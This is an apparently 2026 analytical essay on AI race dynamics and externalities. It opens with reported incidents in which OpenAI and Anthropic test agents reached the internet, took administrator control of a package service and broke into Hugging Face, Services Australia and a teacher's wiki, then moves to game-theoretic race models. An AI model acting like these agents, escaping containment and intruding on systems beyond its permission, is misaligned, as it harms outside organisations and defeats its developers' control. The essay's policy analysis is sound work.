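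The incident also cost OpenAI, which by early August had used 3 million hours of processor time to investigate it. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports estimates from three infrastructure experts that put the value of that time at between $4 million and $15 million, with about $7 million a likely figure. It adds that OpenAI may have taken the computing power from its existing research budget instead of buying more. By October, the wider review was using about 7,000 processors and costing more than $500,000 a day, or roughly $3 per processor-hour, which is consistent with the earlier estimates.

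OpenAI may well have spent more on the investigation than any single victim lost. Services Australia, for example, lost the use of an old statistics portal and many hours of staff time, but it also learned of a weakness that a criminal could have found instead. The outsiders' losses would still be an externality if they didn't affect the decision to run the test. OpenAI's spending afterwards also went mostly into understanding its own models and didn't compensate anyone.

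Suppose a developer can reduce the chance of an intrusion by Δ*p* if it spends *k* on checking its sandbox. The check is worth the money to the developer if

Δ*p* × (*L* + *r* × *E*) > *k*

where *L* is the developer's own loss from an intrusion, *E* the loss to outsiders, and *r* the share of *E* that eventually comes back to the developer through lawsuits, fines or lost business. For everyone taken together, *r* should be 1. Take invented figures: the check costs $300,000 and lowers the chance by five percentage points, the developer would lose $2 million and outsiders $10 million. If none of the outside loss comes back, the check saves the developer only $100,000 on average, so it skips the check. If all of it comes back, the check saves $600,000. The developer's choice changes once *r* passes 40%.

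### How much of the cost comes back?

Victims can recover at best some of their losses through the law. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face. *AI Gone Rogue*, a client note by Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), treats the developers' exposure under the act as an open question after both OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures. No court has decided how to judge intent when an AI program causes an intrusion, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. In the nearest recent ruling, on 5 August, an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in a claim under the act against Perplexity, whose AI agents had covertly accessed Amazon customers' private accounts. Those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling offers little guidance on agents that enter systems without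 anyone telling them to.

Schneier asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI, and compared the intrusion to the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released as an experiment in 1988 and that spread across the early internet. The courts convicted the student under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But he had released the worm on purpose, even if he hadn't intended the damage, whereas OpenAI had meant to contain its agents.

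Negligence is a more promising theory than the hacking statute, according to Mondaq's article. A victim would argue that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care by deliberately running capable models with their filters off in an environment it had not adequately contained. In Britain, the law firm Mishcon de Reya says the 1990 hacking law may not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that later causes harm. Australia's task force is considering whether OpenAI committed a criminal offence, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

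A lawsuit also needs a plaintiff who knows about the harm. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed nothing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the Australian inquiry that Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's email. If a victim has a 50% chance of finding out and a 40% chance of then winning in court, and a win recovers half of its loss, the victim recovers 10% of its loss on average, far below the 40% in the example above. A developer faces more legal risk if it searches its records thoroughly and reports what it finds than if it doesn't look.

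Mandatory reporting would reduce that penalty for honesty, because a developer that stayed silent would be breaking the law. Kwon said OpenAI would support such rules, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Faster notice is possible. Anthropic notified its partner and began contacting the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents. OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government to a later breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, which attributes the speed to new real-time monitoring.

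Officials can burden a developer without waiting for a victim to sue. In their letter of 3 August, the 15 attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal law (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked it to preserve its records and to stop this kind of security test until it could show that it could run one safely. They didn't claim any money, but pausing the tests could still burden OpenAI, since a developer that can't measure a model's hacking ability will find it harder to decide what safeguards the model needs before release.

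After OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The figure was an opening demand and doesn't show how much Hugging Face lost. Delangue had probably weakened his bargaining position by saying publicly that he believed there was no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

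Damage to its reputation may cost OpenAI more than any of this. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expects its handling of the intrusion to affect the opening price. Even a small fall in the value of so large a company would exceed the cost of the investigation. But a company's reputation suffers only for harm that people hear about. Many observers praised OpenAI for its candour, and its customers had little reason of their own to leave, because the intrusion didn't touch their data. The teacher with the chemistry wiki doesn't have the influence over the share price that those observers and customers have.

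### Did the race cause these incidents?

Many leaders in the industry blame competition for insufficient caution. These incidents support that view less than they first appear to, because people can carelessly leave a connection open even when they have no competitors, and the student who wrote the Morris worm had no product to sell.

The Hugging Face case fits the claim best. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of its package service. It made repairs and resumed its security tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were online again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure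 to notice and act on several warnings.

Resuming after two days looks hasty. The attorneys general also quoted press reports, based on accounts from four people familiar with OpenAI's practices, that the company often ran several tests at once and staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. At a security conference in August, an OpenAI engineer said that the company was now "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", which implies that OpenAI had been dividing the same people and machines between security and speed.

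None of this shows that OpenAI moved quickly because of a rival. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance, which is an internal communication problem. Some of the precautions would also have taken little time, and competition explains skipping those less well than it explains skipping a safeguard that takes three months. ExploitGym's creators said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI could have set aside the tasks that no model had solved, at least in runs meant only to compare models. Delangue told Forlini that constant monitoring of agents' records was the "101" of the field.

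Anthropic's case looks even more like ordinary error. Neither the company nor Irregular knew that the connection was open, and Anthropic concedes that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped. Once it started looking, it found all three incidents by the following day. The earliest had been in its records since April. OpenAI's announcement had given Anthropic a better idea of what to look for, so an earlier search might have taken longer, but hardly long enough for Anthropic to lose ground to a rival.

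In the Medicare case, the delay after discovery is more suspicious than the intrusion. A company about to sell shares has an obvious motive to keep bad news quiet. OpenAI says it wanted to establish the facts first, and Kwon added that staff had treated the matter as a technical one to settle with technical counterparts. Either haste or bureaucracy could explain the delay. The published accounts of the wikis and of Google's test are too sparse to support a judgement either way.

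Even a company with no competitors would spend too little on preventing harm that falls on other people, so this externality explains much of the pattern without any race. OpenAI and Anthropic both guarded themselves and their customers better than they guarded strangers. OpenAI took its package service offline after its own systems had broken down, and an alert about agents' activity on its own infrastructure finally led it to the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic had kept its tests separate from its sensitive systems and its customers' data but hadn't checked that they were separate from other people's systems. One innocent reason is that a company can install alarms on its own machines and not on other people's. But it can also monitor what its agents send out, and both companies have since promised to do more of that.

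Competition could still make the externality worse. If a rival is close behind, each day spent on checks costs the developer more, so *k* rises in the formula and the developer skips more checks. To show that this happened in any of the incidents, an investigator would need evidence such as a message in which a manager refused staff more time because another company was about to release a model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes such an exchange. Wijk and colleagues were not looking for one, since they investigated the agents' behaviour and left out the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's response. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and The Decoder reports that each could take weeks or months. METR proposes tracing the behaviour to particular training runs, which would explain why the agents acted as they did, but investigators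 would also need the release schedule to learn why nobody stopped them.

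## What is a Moloch problem, and is this one?

When a company hurries a release, it may be making a mistake even from its own point of view, or it may be doing the best it can given what its rivals are doing. You can't tell which from the release schedule. People who believe the second explanation often call the situation a Moloch problem. The name comes from Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander, an American psychiatrist, took it from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which the ancient god Moloch stands for whatever makes modern civilisation cruel. The essay is about why a bad arrangement can last when everyone living under it would prefer a different one.

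One of its examples is a lake with a thousand identical fish farms. In clean water each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's profit by $1, so with no filters they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each makes $700. Then one owner switches his filter off. He saves $300, loses $1 to his own waste and makes $999, while the others make $699. Other owners copy him. By the time 400 filters are off, the farms without them make only $600, and those still filtering make $300. Even so, an owner who switches his filter back on loses $299 a month. A voluntary pact doesn't solve this, because an owner earns the most by being the only one outside it.

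In another example, rats compete for survival instead of profit, and the losers die out rather than becoming poorer like the fish farmer who keeps his filter. The rats reach an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They breed until food runs short. A few rats then give up art to forage for longer, and slightly more of their young survive. After enough generations, no rat makes art, although the rats never decided as a group to give it up.

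Alexander calls such situations multipolar traps. Competitors find that they can get ahead by giving up something they all value. Once everyone has given it up, nobody is ahead any more, and they have all lost it. A situation fits this description if:

- each competitor gains by giving up the shared value;
- all of them would prefer that everyone kept it;
- none of them can make the others keep it;
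- a competitor that keeps it alone loses its place.

Any competitor can stop on its own if abstaining wouldn't make it lose its place, and competitors have no reason to negotiate joint restraint unless they all prefer it. Whether AI developers are in a trap therefore depends on what they want as well as on how hard they compete.

Alexander also asks why life isn't much worse than it is. Part of his answer is that some competitors have resources to spare, some kinds of ruthlessness run into physical limits, and laws and customs restrain people if someone enforces them. Companies also have to please their customers and workers. A coffee grower can't let quality fall far without losing buyers, or cut wages far without losing workers. But a rare bird that lives on the plantation has no such protection, because it is neither a customer nor a worker. The teacher whose chemistry wiki OpenAI's agents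 edited was in roughly the same position.

Dan Hendrycks, an American AI safety researcher, and his co-authors applied this reasoning to AI in 2023. They described races between companies and between armed forces, and argued that choices that make sense for each participant could be disastrous for all. In their military example, commanders believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of a superhuman AI, and that holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. If they regard defeat as the end of their country, they may accept the 10% risk.

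### Four games from one set of payoffs

Whether two developers are in a trap depends partly on how dangerous speed is to them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) illustrates this with a game. In each round, two companies choose between Safe and Unsafe development. They divide 4 units in proportion to their speeds, 1 for Safe and 1.5 for Unsafe, and a Safe company spends 1 unit on precautions. If both are Safe, each receives 2 and keeps 1. If only one is Unsafe, it keeps 2.4, while the Safe company receives 1.6 and keeps 0.6. If both are Unsafe, each keeps 2.

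At the end of the game, a setback may wipe out everything a company has earned, but only if it finished first or tied for first. The chance of a setback is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a first-place company that chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds faces a 20% risk. A company that chooses Unsafe in every round always faces the full maximum, because no rival can move faster and finish ahead of it.

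A simplified version of the game is enough to illustrate the trap. It has a single round and no prize for finishing first. An Unsafe company's payoff is multiplied by (1 − *p*), where *p* is its chance of losing everything, and a Safe company keeps its whole payoff. Three comparisons then decide what the companies want:

- Both prefer mutual speed to mutual safety if 2 × (1 − *p*) > 1, which means *p* is below 50%.
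- Unsafe is the better reply to a Safe rival if 2.4 × (1 − *p*) > 1, which means *p* is below about 58%.
- Unsafe is the better reply to an Unsafe rival if 2 × (1 − *p*) > 0.6, which means *p* is below 70%.

The table shows one value of *p* from each of the resulting ranges.

| *p* | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.92 | 0.60 | Deadlock |
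| 55% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 0.60 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 65% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.60 | Stag hunt |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.60 | Safety always pays |

At 20%, both companies go fast, and neither would want the race to stop. Game theorists call this a deadlock, and Fernández Domingos and Han use that term for their round payoffs before they add risk.

At 55%, each company does better by being Unsafe whatever the other does, yet both end up with 0.90 when each could have had 1.00. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each gain by informing on the other. It comes closest to what Alexander describes. A promise to be Safe can't be relied on here unless something punishes a company for breaking it, because each company gains by breaking its promise even if it is sure the other will keep its own.

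At 65%, a company prefers to be Safe if its rival is Safe, and Unsafe if its rival is Unsafe. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each leave to catch a hare alone. A company in a stag hunt will be Safe without any threat of punishment if it is confident enough that its rival will be Safe too. Inspections or a record of past conduct might provide that confidence.

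In this version, the prisoner's dilemma covers only about eight percentage points. The full game also awards 100 units to the company that finishes first, which changes the results considerably. Over an average game of nine rounds, two companies that are always Safe split the prize and get 59 units each. Two that are always Unsafe get 68 each before accounting for risk. An Unsafe company facing a Safe one gets 121.6 before accounting for risk, and its rival gets 5.4. From these totals, Fernández Domingos and Han calculate boundaries at about 13%, 52% and 92%.

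| Type of game | One round, no prize | Full game with prize |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Below 50% | Below 13% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 50–58% | 13–52% |
| Stag hunt | 58–70% | 52–92% |
| Safety always pays | Above 70% | Above 92% |

The prize makes the range of risks that create a prisoner's dilemma nearly five times as wide. Even a moderate risk, which the companies would accept in the simpler version, is enough to put them in the dilemma. So it matters a great deal whether AI markets go to whoever arrives first. If travellers will readily switch to a safer booking agent released three months later, the left-hand column is the better guide.

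These boundaries assume that each company picks one policy and sticks to it. A company that can change its choice between rounds can beat an always-Safe rival by being Unsafe once and Safe from then on. It finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, its own risk is only 10%, and it can expect about 99 units instead of 59. For this reason, Fernández Domingos and Han find that when companies can use strategies that react to the rival, two always-Safe companies are not stable at any of the three risk levels studied. An agreement between real developers would have the same weakness if skipping one test could decide who released first.

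### When outsiders bear the loss

In this game, a company that finishes behind keeps its earnings however recklessly it developed its AI (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). All the danger falls on the companies that take the risk, whereas much of the damage from the 2026 incidents fell on other organisations, such as Hugging Face and Services Australia.

The one-round example can include such outsiders. The chance of an accident stays at 55%, but the developer bears only a fifth of the loss and outsiders bear the rest. The developer now loses 11% of its payoff on average, as if *p* were 11%. Two Unsafe developers expect 1.78 units each, well above the 1.00 they would each get if both were Safe. Each also leaves outsiders with an expected loss of 0.88. After subtracting that loss, an Unsafe developer produces 0.90 units and a Safe one produces 1.00, so the world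 as a whole loses from their speed exactly as it did in the prisoner's dilemma, but the developers themselves no longer lose.

If these two developers met to negotiate, neither would want to slow down, because each gains 0.78 units more from speed than it would from joint restraint. Removing the rival wouldn't help either, since a single developer with all 4 units to itself would make 3 by being Safe and about 3.6 by being Unsafe.

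This is an externality, which people easily mistake for a trap because both leave the world worse off than it needs to be. The fish farms are a trap because the farmers pollute the water they fish in. If the waste flowed straight out of the lake to a village downstream, the farmers would have no reason to want an agreement to filter it, and the villagers would need a court or a regulator.

The Ford Pinto, one of the commercial precedents that Hendrycks and his co-authors give for an AI race, shows how hard it can be to tell whether competition forced a company's decision or the company just didn't expect to pay for the harm. In their account, Ford knew in the 1970s that the Pinto's fuel tank could explode in a crash, and decided that $11 per car was too much to pay for a repair. Competition may have pushed Ford to cut costs, but it is hard to believe that spending another $11 per car would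 have driven it out of the car market. Ford's decision fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

The two problems also call for different remedies, and solving one can expose the other. Fines, lawsuits and compulsory reporting make a developer bear more of the loss it causes. In the example, a developer that bore all of it would face a *p* of 55% again. That puts both developers back in the prisoner's dilemma, where they would prefer that both slow down but each is still better off going fast. Holding developers liable only for the damage might therefore make companies that were content with the race want help to leave it. A regulator could avoid this by requiring the precautions directly, or by setting the penalty high enough that each developer is better off slowing down whatever its rival does.

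### Do developers simply think the risk is small?

A developer that puts its own risk at 10% is in a deadlock in the one-round game, so it isn't trapped. It may also expect AI to bring cures for diseases and higher incomes, which would reach most people whichever company developed it first. Its staff would die in a global catastrophe along with everyone else, so they have a strong reason to take the danger seriously. On this view, people who want AI to slow down and people who don't are having an ordinary disagreement about facts and values, and nobody is being forced to act against their own wishes.

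Experts disagree about the risk. In a Time article, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Katja Grace (2023) cites a survey in which nearly half of AI researchers saw a significant probability of extremely bad outcomes, including human extinction. The others presumably saw a lower probability. The people who set release dates may be more optimistic than the researchers who answered the survey.

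A low estimate doesn't rule out a trap, though, because developers decide how carefully to build AI as well as whether to build it. An executive might accept a 10% risk in exchange for AI's benefits and still want an extra year of tests before connecting the most capable models. If she skips that year only because her rivals would, she is in a prisoner's dilemma over testing, even though she doesn't want to stop building AI. Many people who worry about races don't want a permanent ban either, so the argument that developers like AI too much to be trapped doesn't address their concern.

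Competition can also influence the estimate, because a manager who would fall behind rivals by waiting has a motive to believe that waiting is unnecessary. Outsiders can't distinguish this belief from honest optimism, and the manager may not be able to either.

A developer's lobbying is a better test than its speeches of whether it wants everyone to slow down. If it does, it should support a specific, enforceable rule that binds itself as well as its rivals, even while it goes as fast as it can. A developer that is happy with the present pace should oppose such a rule. The test isn't perfect, since a large company may support a rule because smaller rivals can't afford to follow it.

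### Would a selfish developer race towards a catastrophe?

Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, has a more fundamental objection. People who fear that someone will build a machine that destroys humanity could respond by building another powerful machine first. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that they should at least consider averting such machines altogether while it is unclear how dangerous they are. Her article for Time adds that one side can pull ahead and win a conventional arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she accepts that developers are going fast and call what they are doing a race. She denies that this shows they are in one, just as chess champions who play each other aggressively aren't necessarily in a tournament. Her reason is that it isn't clear that going fast is good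 for developers, even selfishly.

Her objection shows a gap in the military example. If racing removed the danger of defeat, a commander would accept a 10% chance of extinction as long as he thought extinction was less than about ten times as bad as losing the war. But the enemy can race too, and if racing gives the commander only an even chance of winning, he should accept the risk only if extinction is less than about five times as bad as defeat. Most people would surely say extinction is far worse than that.

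To test the objection for companies, suppose in the one-round game that each Unsafe developer has a separate chance *r* of causing a disaster that takes everything from both. Two Unsafe developers then expect 2 × (1 − *r*)² each. A Safe developer with an Unsafe rival expects only 0.6 × (1 − *r*), because its own caution no longer protects it from disaster. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma when *r* is between about 29% and 58%. At *r* = 40%, each developer still does better by being Unsafe, although the chance of disaster is 64% if both are.

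So a selfish developer can rationally race towards a disaster if it regards the disaster as no worse than earning nothing, though few people regard their own death that way. If the disaster counts as losing 10 units, ten times what each developer would earn if both were Safe, the range that produces a prisoner's dilemma shrinks to about 4% to 11%. Above about 12%, a selfish developer should be Safe whatever its rival does.

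The figure of 10 units is invented, but whatever the figure, the worse a developer thinks a catastrophe would be, the smaller the risk at which racing stops being in its own interest. Grace's objection is therefore strong against an executive who puts the chance of extinction at 20% and races anyway. Self-interest alone doesn't explain his choice well. He may care more about winning than the example allows, or not fully believe his own estimate. The objection is weaker at a risk of a few per cent, where each developer can tell itself that it adds only a little to the danger its rival has already created.

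He may also believe that he would be more careful than whoever would otherwise come first. The article for Time describes the worry that if a safer lab pauses, the future may be in the hands of a more reckless one. This worry justifies speed only if coming first stops the reckless lab or makes it safer. Otherwise, the careful lab just adds its own risk to the reckless lab's. A careful lab in the lead might share its safety methods or help shape regulation, but it might also show the others what is possible and give them a reason to hurry.

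### Can talk of a race create one?

Fernández Domingos and Han cite a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, *An AI race for strategic advantage*, among work warning that race rhetoric can undermine cooperation on responsible AI development. In a stag hunt, cooperating is the best choice only for players who expect others to cooperate, so talk of a race could lead developers to race because they expect others to.

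In the one-round game with *p* at 60%, a developer should choose Safe only if it is at least 83% confident that its rival will too. A developer that is 90% confident therefore chooses Safe. If a year of speeches about winning the race lowers its confidence to 70%, Unsafe becomes the better choice. The rival has heard the same speeches and makes the same calculation. Each company then sees the other choose Unsafe and concludes that the speeches were right, although both would have chosen Safe if they had trusted each other a little more.

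The effect depends heavily on the risk. At a 65% risk, a developer needs to be only about 38% confident, so the same speeches wouldn't change its best choice. Talk also doesn't change the best choice in a deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma, where Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. In a prisoner's dilemma, it could still do harm by persuading governments that trying to negotiate an enforceable agreement is hopeless.

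Calling AI a Moloch problem can have the same effect as calling it a race. Someone who hears that competition keeps every company from being careful has less reason to expect care from any of them. Alexander's essay treats laws and customs as ways out of many traps, but someone who knows only the name may not know this. This arithmetic doesn't show that talk has changed what any developer did. To show that, a historian would need to find a company that trusted its rivals, lost that trust because of what people were saying, and then dropped a precaution.

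### Moloch as an excuse

Alexander personified the system as Moloch to show how little anyone controls it. He argues that in a competitive enough market, even decent employers have to treat their workers badly or go out of business. A company under milder pressure can use the same argument to make its choices look unavoidable.

Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and adopted a capped-profit structure in 2019, when it needed capital to keep up with better-funded rivals. They see this as competitive pressure overcoming good intentions. But OpenAI needed that capital only because it wanted to stay at the frontier, and its leaders could have chosen to do smaller or different work. People usually reply that another company would have taken its place. That may be mostly true, but a replacement would have needed time to hire people and raise money, so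 leaving could still have slowed AI development somewhat.

Being caught in a real trap also doesn't excuse everything people do there. A fish farmer who says he can't afford to filter alone has a fair point. But if he then campaigns against a law that would make every farm filter, he can no longer blame the other farmers.

The excuse fails most clearly for easy precautions, such as searching old test records or setting aside tasks that no model had solved. Anthropic or OpenAI could have taken these without losing its place. Leaving browsing out of a consumer product comes much closer to Alexander's description. Even then, the developers probably wouldn't all prefer a market without browsing agents. They are more likely to all want a few more months of testing before each release.

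Training on the live web falls between these cases. When OpenAI gave up training its frontier models this way, its leaders either didn't expect to fall behind the frontier or thought the danger justified falling behind.

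## What do mathematical models say makes a race more dangerous?

A company with a long lead can be more cautious than one with a rival just behind it. Several research groups have turned ideas like this into mathematical models. They vary the number of rivals, the size of the lead or the severity of a disaster, then calculate what each competitor would do. The models can show what companies would do if they had certain goals and knew certain facts, but not how real companies behave.

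Nearly all of these models assume that time or money a competitor spends on safety can't be spent on getting ahead. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes how a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. The models' assumption fits a three-month test programme better than precautions that take little time or money, such as searching old test records.

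### A leader with a rival close behind

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first, which ends the race. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

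A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the second team to overtake. If the leader chooses *s*, the second team can overtake only with a safety level just below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth *s* × (1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the second team then receives 1 − *e*. The second team stays behind if

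*s* − Δ ≤ *s* × (1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ Δ / *e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ / *e*, or complete safety if Δ / *e* is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.8, the second team could overtake it with a safety level just below 0.5. The second team would do so, because overtaking would be worth about 0.5 to it and staying behind only 0.4. At an enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

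These results depend on how bad the teams think a disaster would be. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, Armstrong and colleagues treat a disaster as equally bad for every team, with a payoff of 0. But a team with an enmity of 1 also gets 0 when a rival succeeds, so a disaster is no worse for it than losing. If a disaster instead costs each team an extra amount *D*, making its payoff −*D*, the same steps give a safety level of Δ × (1 + *D*) / *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, a *D* of 1 doubles the leader's safety level to 0.6, and a *D* of about 2.3 makes even this leader completely safe.

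### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the best two, so the leader can take fewer safety precautions without losing its lead. With *n* teams, the average gap is μ / (*n* + 1). If μ is 1, the gap falls from a third with two teams to a sixth with five.

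Information has a less obvious effect. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when μ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Two completely safe teams that know neither team's capabilities each expect to win half the time. If one team cuts its safety level by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point, but its AI also becomes one point more dangerous in the half of cases it would have won anyway. These effects cancel, so the team gains nothing from the cut. If both teams can see the capabilities, they will often find that the gap is small. The trailing team then knows that a modest safety cut would put it ahead, and the leader has to cut its own safety level to prevent this.

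Neither effect always holds. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first out of five than out of two.

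Frontier developers know a good deal about each other because they publish test scores. On BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure information online, three leading models scored within about a point of each other. Taken literally, the result on information suggests that developers would be safer if they stopped publishing such scores. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can undermine trust and make agreements harder to reach. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep up a slower pace. These findings are compatible because a company that makes a single choice can't react to a narrow gap it doesn't know about, while a company that has agreed to slow down needs to see whether its rival is doing the same.

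### When forcing caution does harm

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) find that a rule requiring everyone to be careful helps only at some levels of risk. Their model uses the same basic payoffs as the game by Fernández Domingos and Han described earlier, in which companies earn revenue in each round and race for a final prize. Here an Unsafe company moves *v* times as fast as a Safe one but has a chance *p* of losing everything in a setback. An inspector may also catch it in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

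The companies copy whichever companies are doing better, rather than calculating their best move. Some always choose Safe, some always choose Unsafe, and some start with Safe and then repeat their rival's last move.

When the prize is close and far larger than the revenue along the way, the result depends only on who wins it, how soon, and whether they keep it. Han and colleagues average payoffs over the rounds played, so reaching the same prize sooner counts for more. Two Safe companies get half the prize each. Two Unsafe companies also get half each, but *v* times as fast, and each keeps its half with probability 1 − *p*. Both are better off Safe if 1 > *v* × (1 − *p*), which means

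*p* > 1 − 1/*v*

To find out which behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues compare how a company does against one Safe rival and one Unsafe rival. A Safe company gets half the prize from the Safe rival and nothing from the Unsafe one. An Unsafe company gets the whole prize from the Safe rival and half from the Unsafe one, three times as much in total. It also gets there *v* times as fast, and keeps its winnings with probability 1 − *p*. Safety therefore spreads only if 1 > 3*v* × (1 − *p*), which means

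*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

If skipping safety makes a company one and a half times as fast, the two boundaries are 33% and 78%.

| Chance of a setback | Better for the companies together | What spreads | Effect of forcing everyone to be Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Makes the companies worse off |
| 33–78% | Safe | Unsafe | Makes them better off |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little, since most are Safe already |

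Suppose the prize is worth 1 and payoffs are averaged over the time a Safe company needs to finish. At a 60% risk, two Safe companies get 0.50 each, while two Unsafe companies get 0.30 each. Unsafe development still spreads, because an Unsafe company with a Safe rival gets 0.60 and the rival gets nothing. At a 20% risk, two Unsafe companies get 0.60 each, so a rule forcing both to be Safe would reduce each company's payoff by a sixth, to 0.50.

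The claim that forced safety does harm at low risk depends on the value of speed. If the companies cared about the prize but not about when it arrived, two Unsafe companies at a 20% risk would get 0.40 each, less than the 0.50 they would get by being Safe. No level of risk would then justify both companies choosing Unsafe. Getting the prize sooner is worth a lot if it is a medicine that saves lives every year, but less if it is a better booking agent.

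This model defines the benefit to society as the average payoff of the companies in the race, so it leaves out losses to outsiders such as Hugging Face. At a 20% risk, the Unsafe choice is no longer justified if each setback also causes outsiders losses worth more than a third of the prize. A regulator who counted these losses would therefore require safety at some risk levels where Han and colleagues would not.

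The middle range, where a rule helps, is wider when there are more competitors. It runs from 33% to 78% with two companies and from 33% to 94% with five, because a larger group is more likely to include an Unsafe company that takes the prize.

Inspections do little in a short race, since losing one round's revenue hardly matters next to the prize. They matter much more when the prize is far away and companies depend on that revenue. In these long races, Han and colleagues also find a reversed dilemma, in which companies are more careful than is good for their own profits. With the model's standard values for revenue and safety costs and no inspections, two companies earn more if both choose Unsafe whenever the risk is below 50%. But companies that copy their rival's last move can keep safe behavior common at any risk above 25%. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking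 when the risk is between those figures. That advice doesn't account for losses to outsiders, so it would be a poor guide for agents that can break into other people's systems.

### More companies, and less of each budget for safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is mainly about how the number of rivals affects the danger of a race. In its model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe for everyone. When more companies share the same total resources, the industry devotes more to speed and less to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

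A much simpler example than theirs shows why. Each of *n* equal companies spends a share *x* of its budget on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of winning is its share of all the money spent on speed, and its AI is safe with probability 1 − *x*. A company gets nothing if it loses or if there is a disaster.

If a company raises its spending on speed by 1%, its chance of winning rises by slightly less than 1%, because its own money is part of the total. With two companies the chance rises by about 0.5%, and with five by about 0.8%. In general the figure is (1 − 1/*n*)%. The same spending lowers the chance that the company's AI is safe by *x* / (1 − *x*)%. The company stops adding speed when the two percentages are equal, which gives

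*x* = (*n* − 1) / (2*n* − 1)

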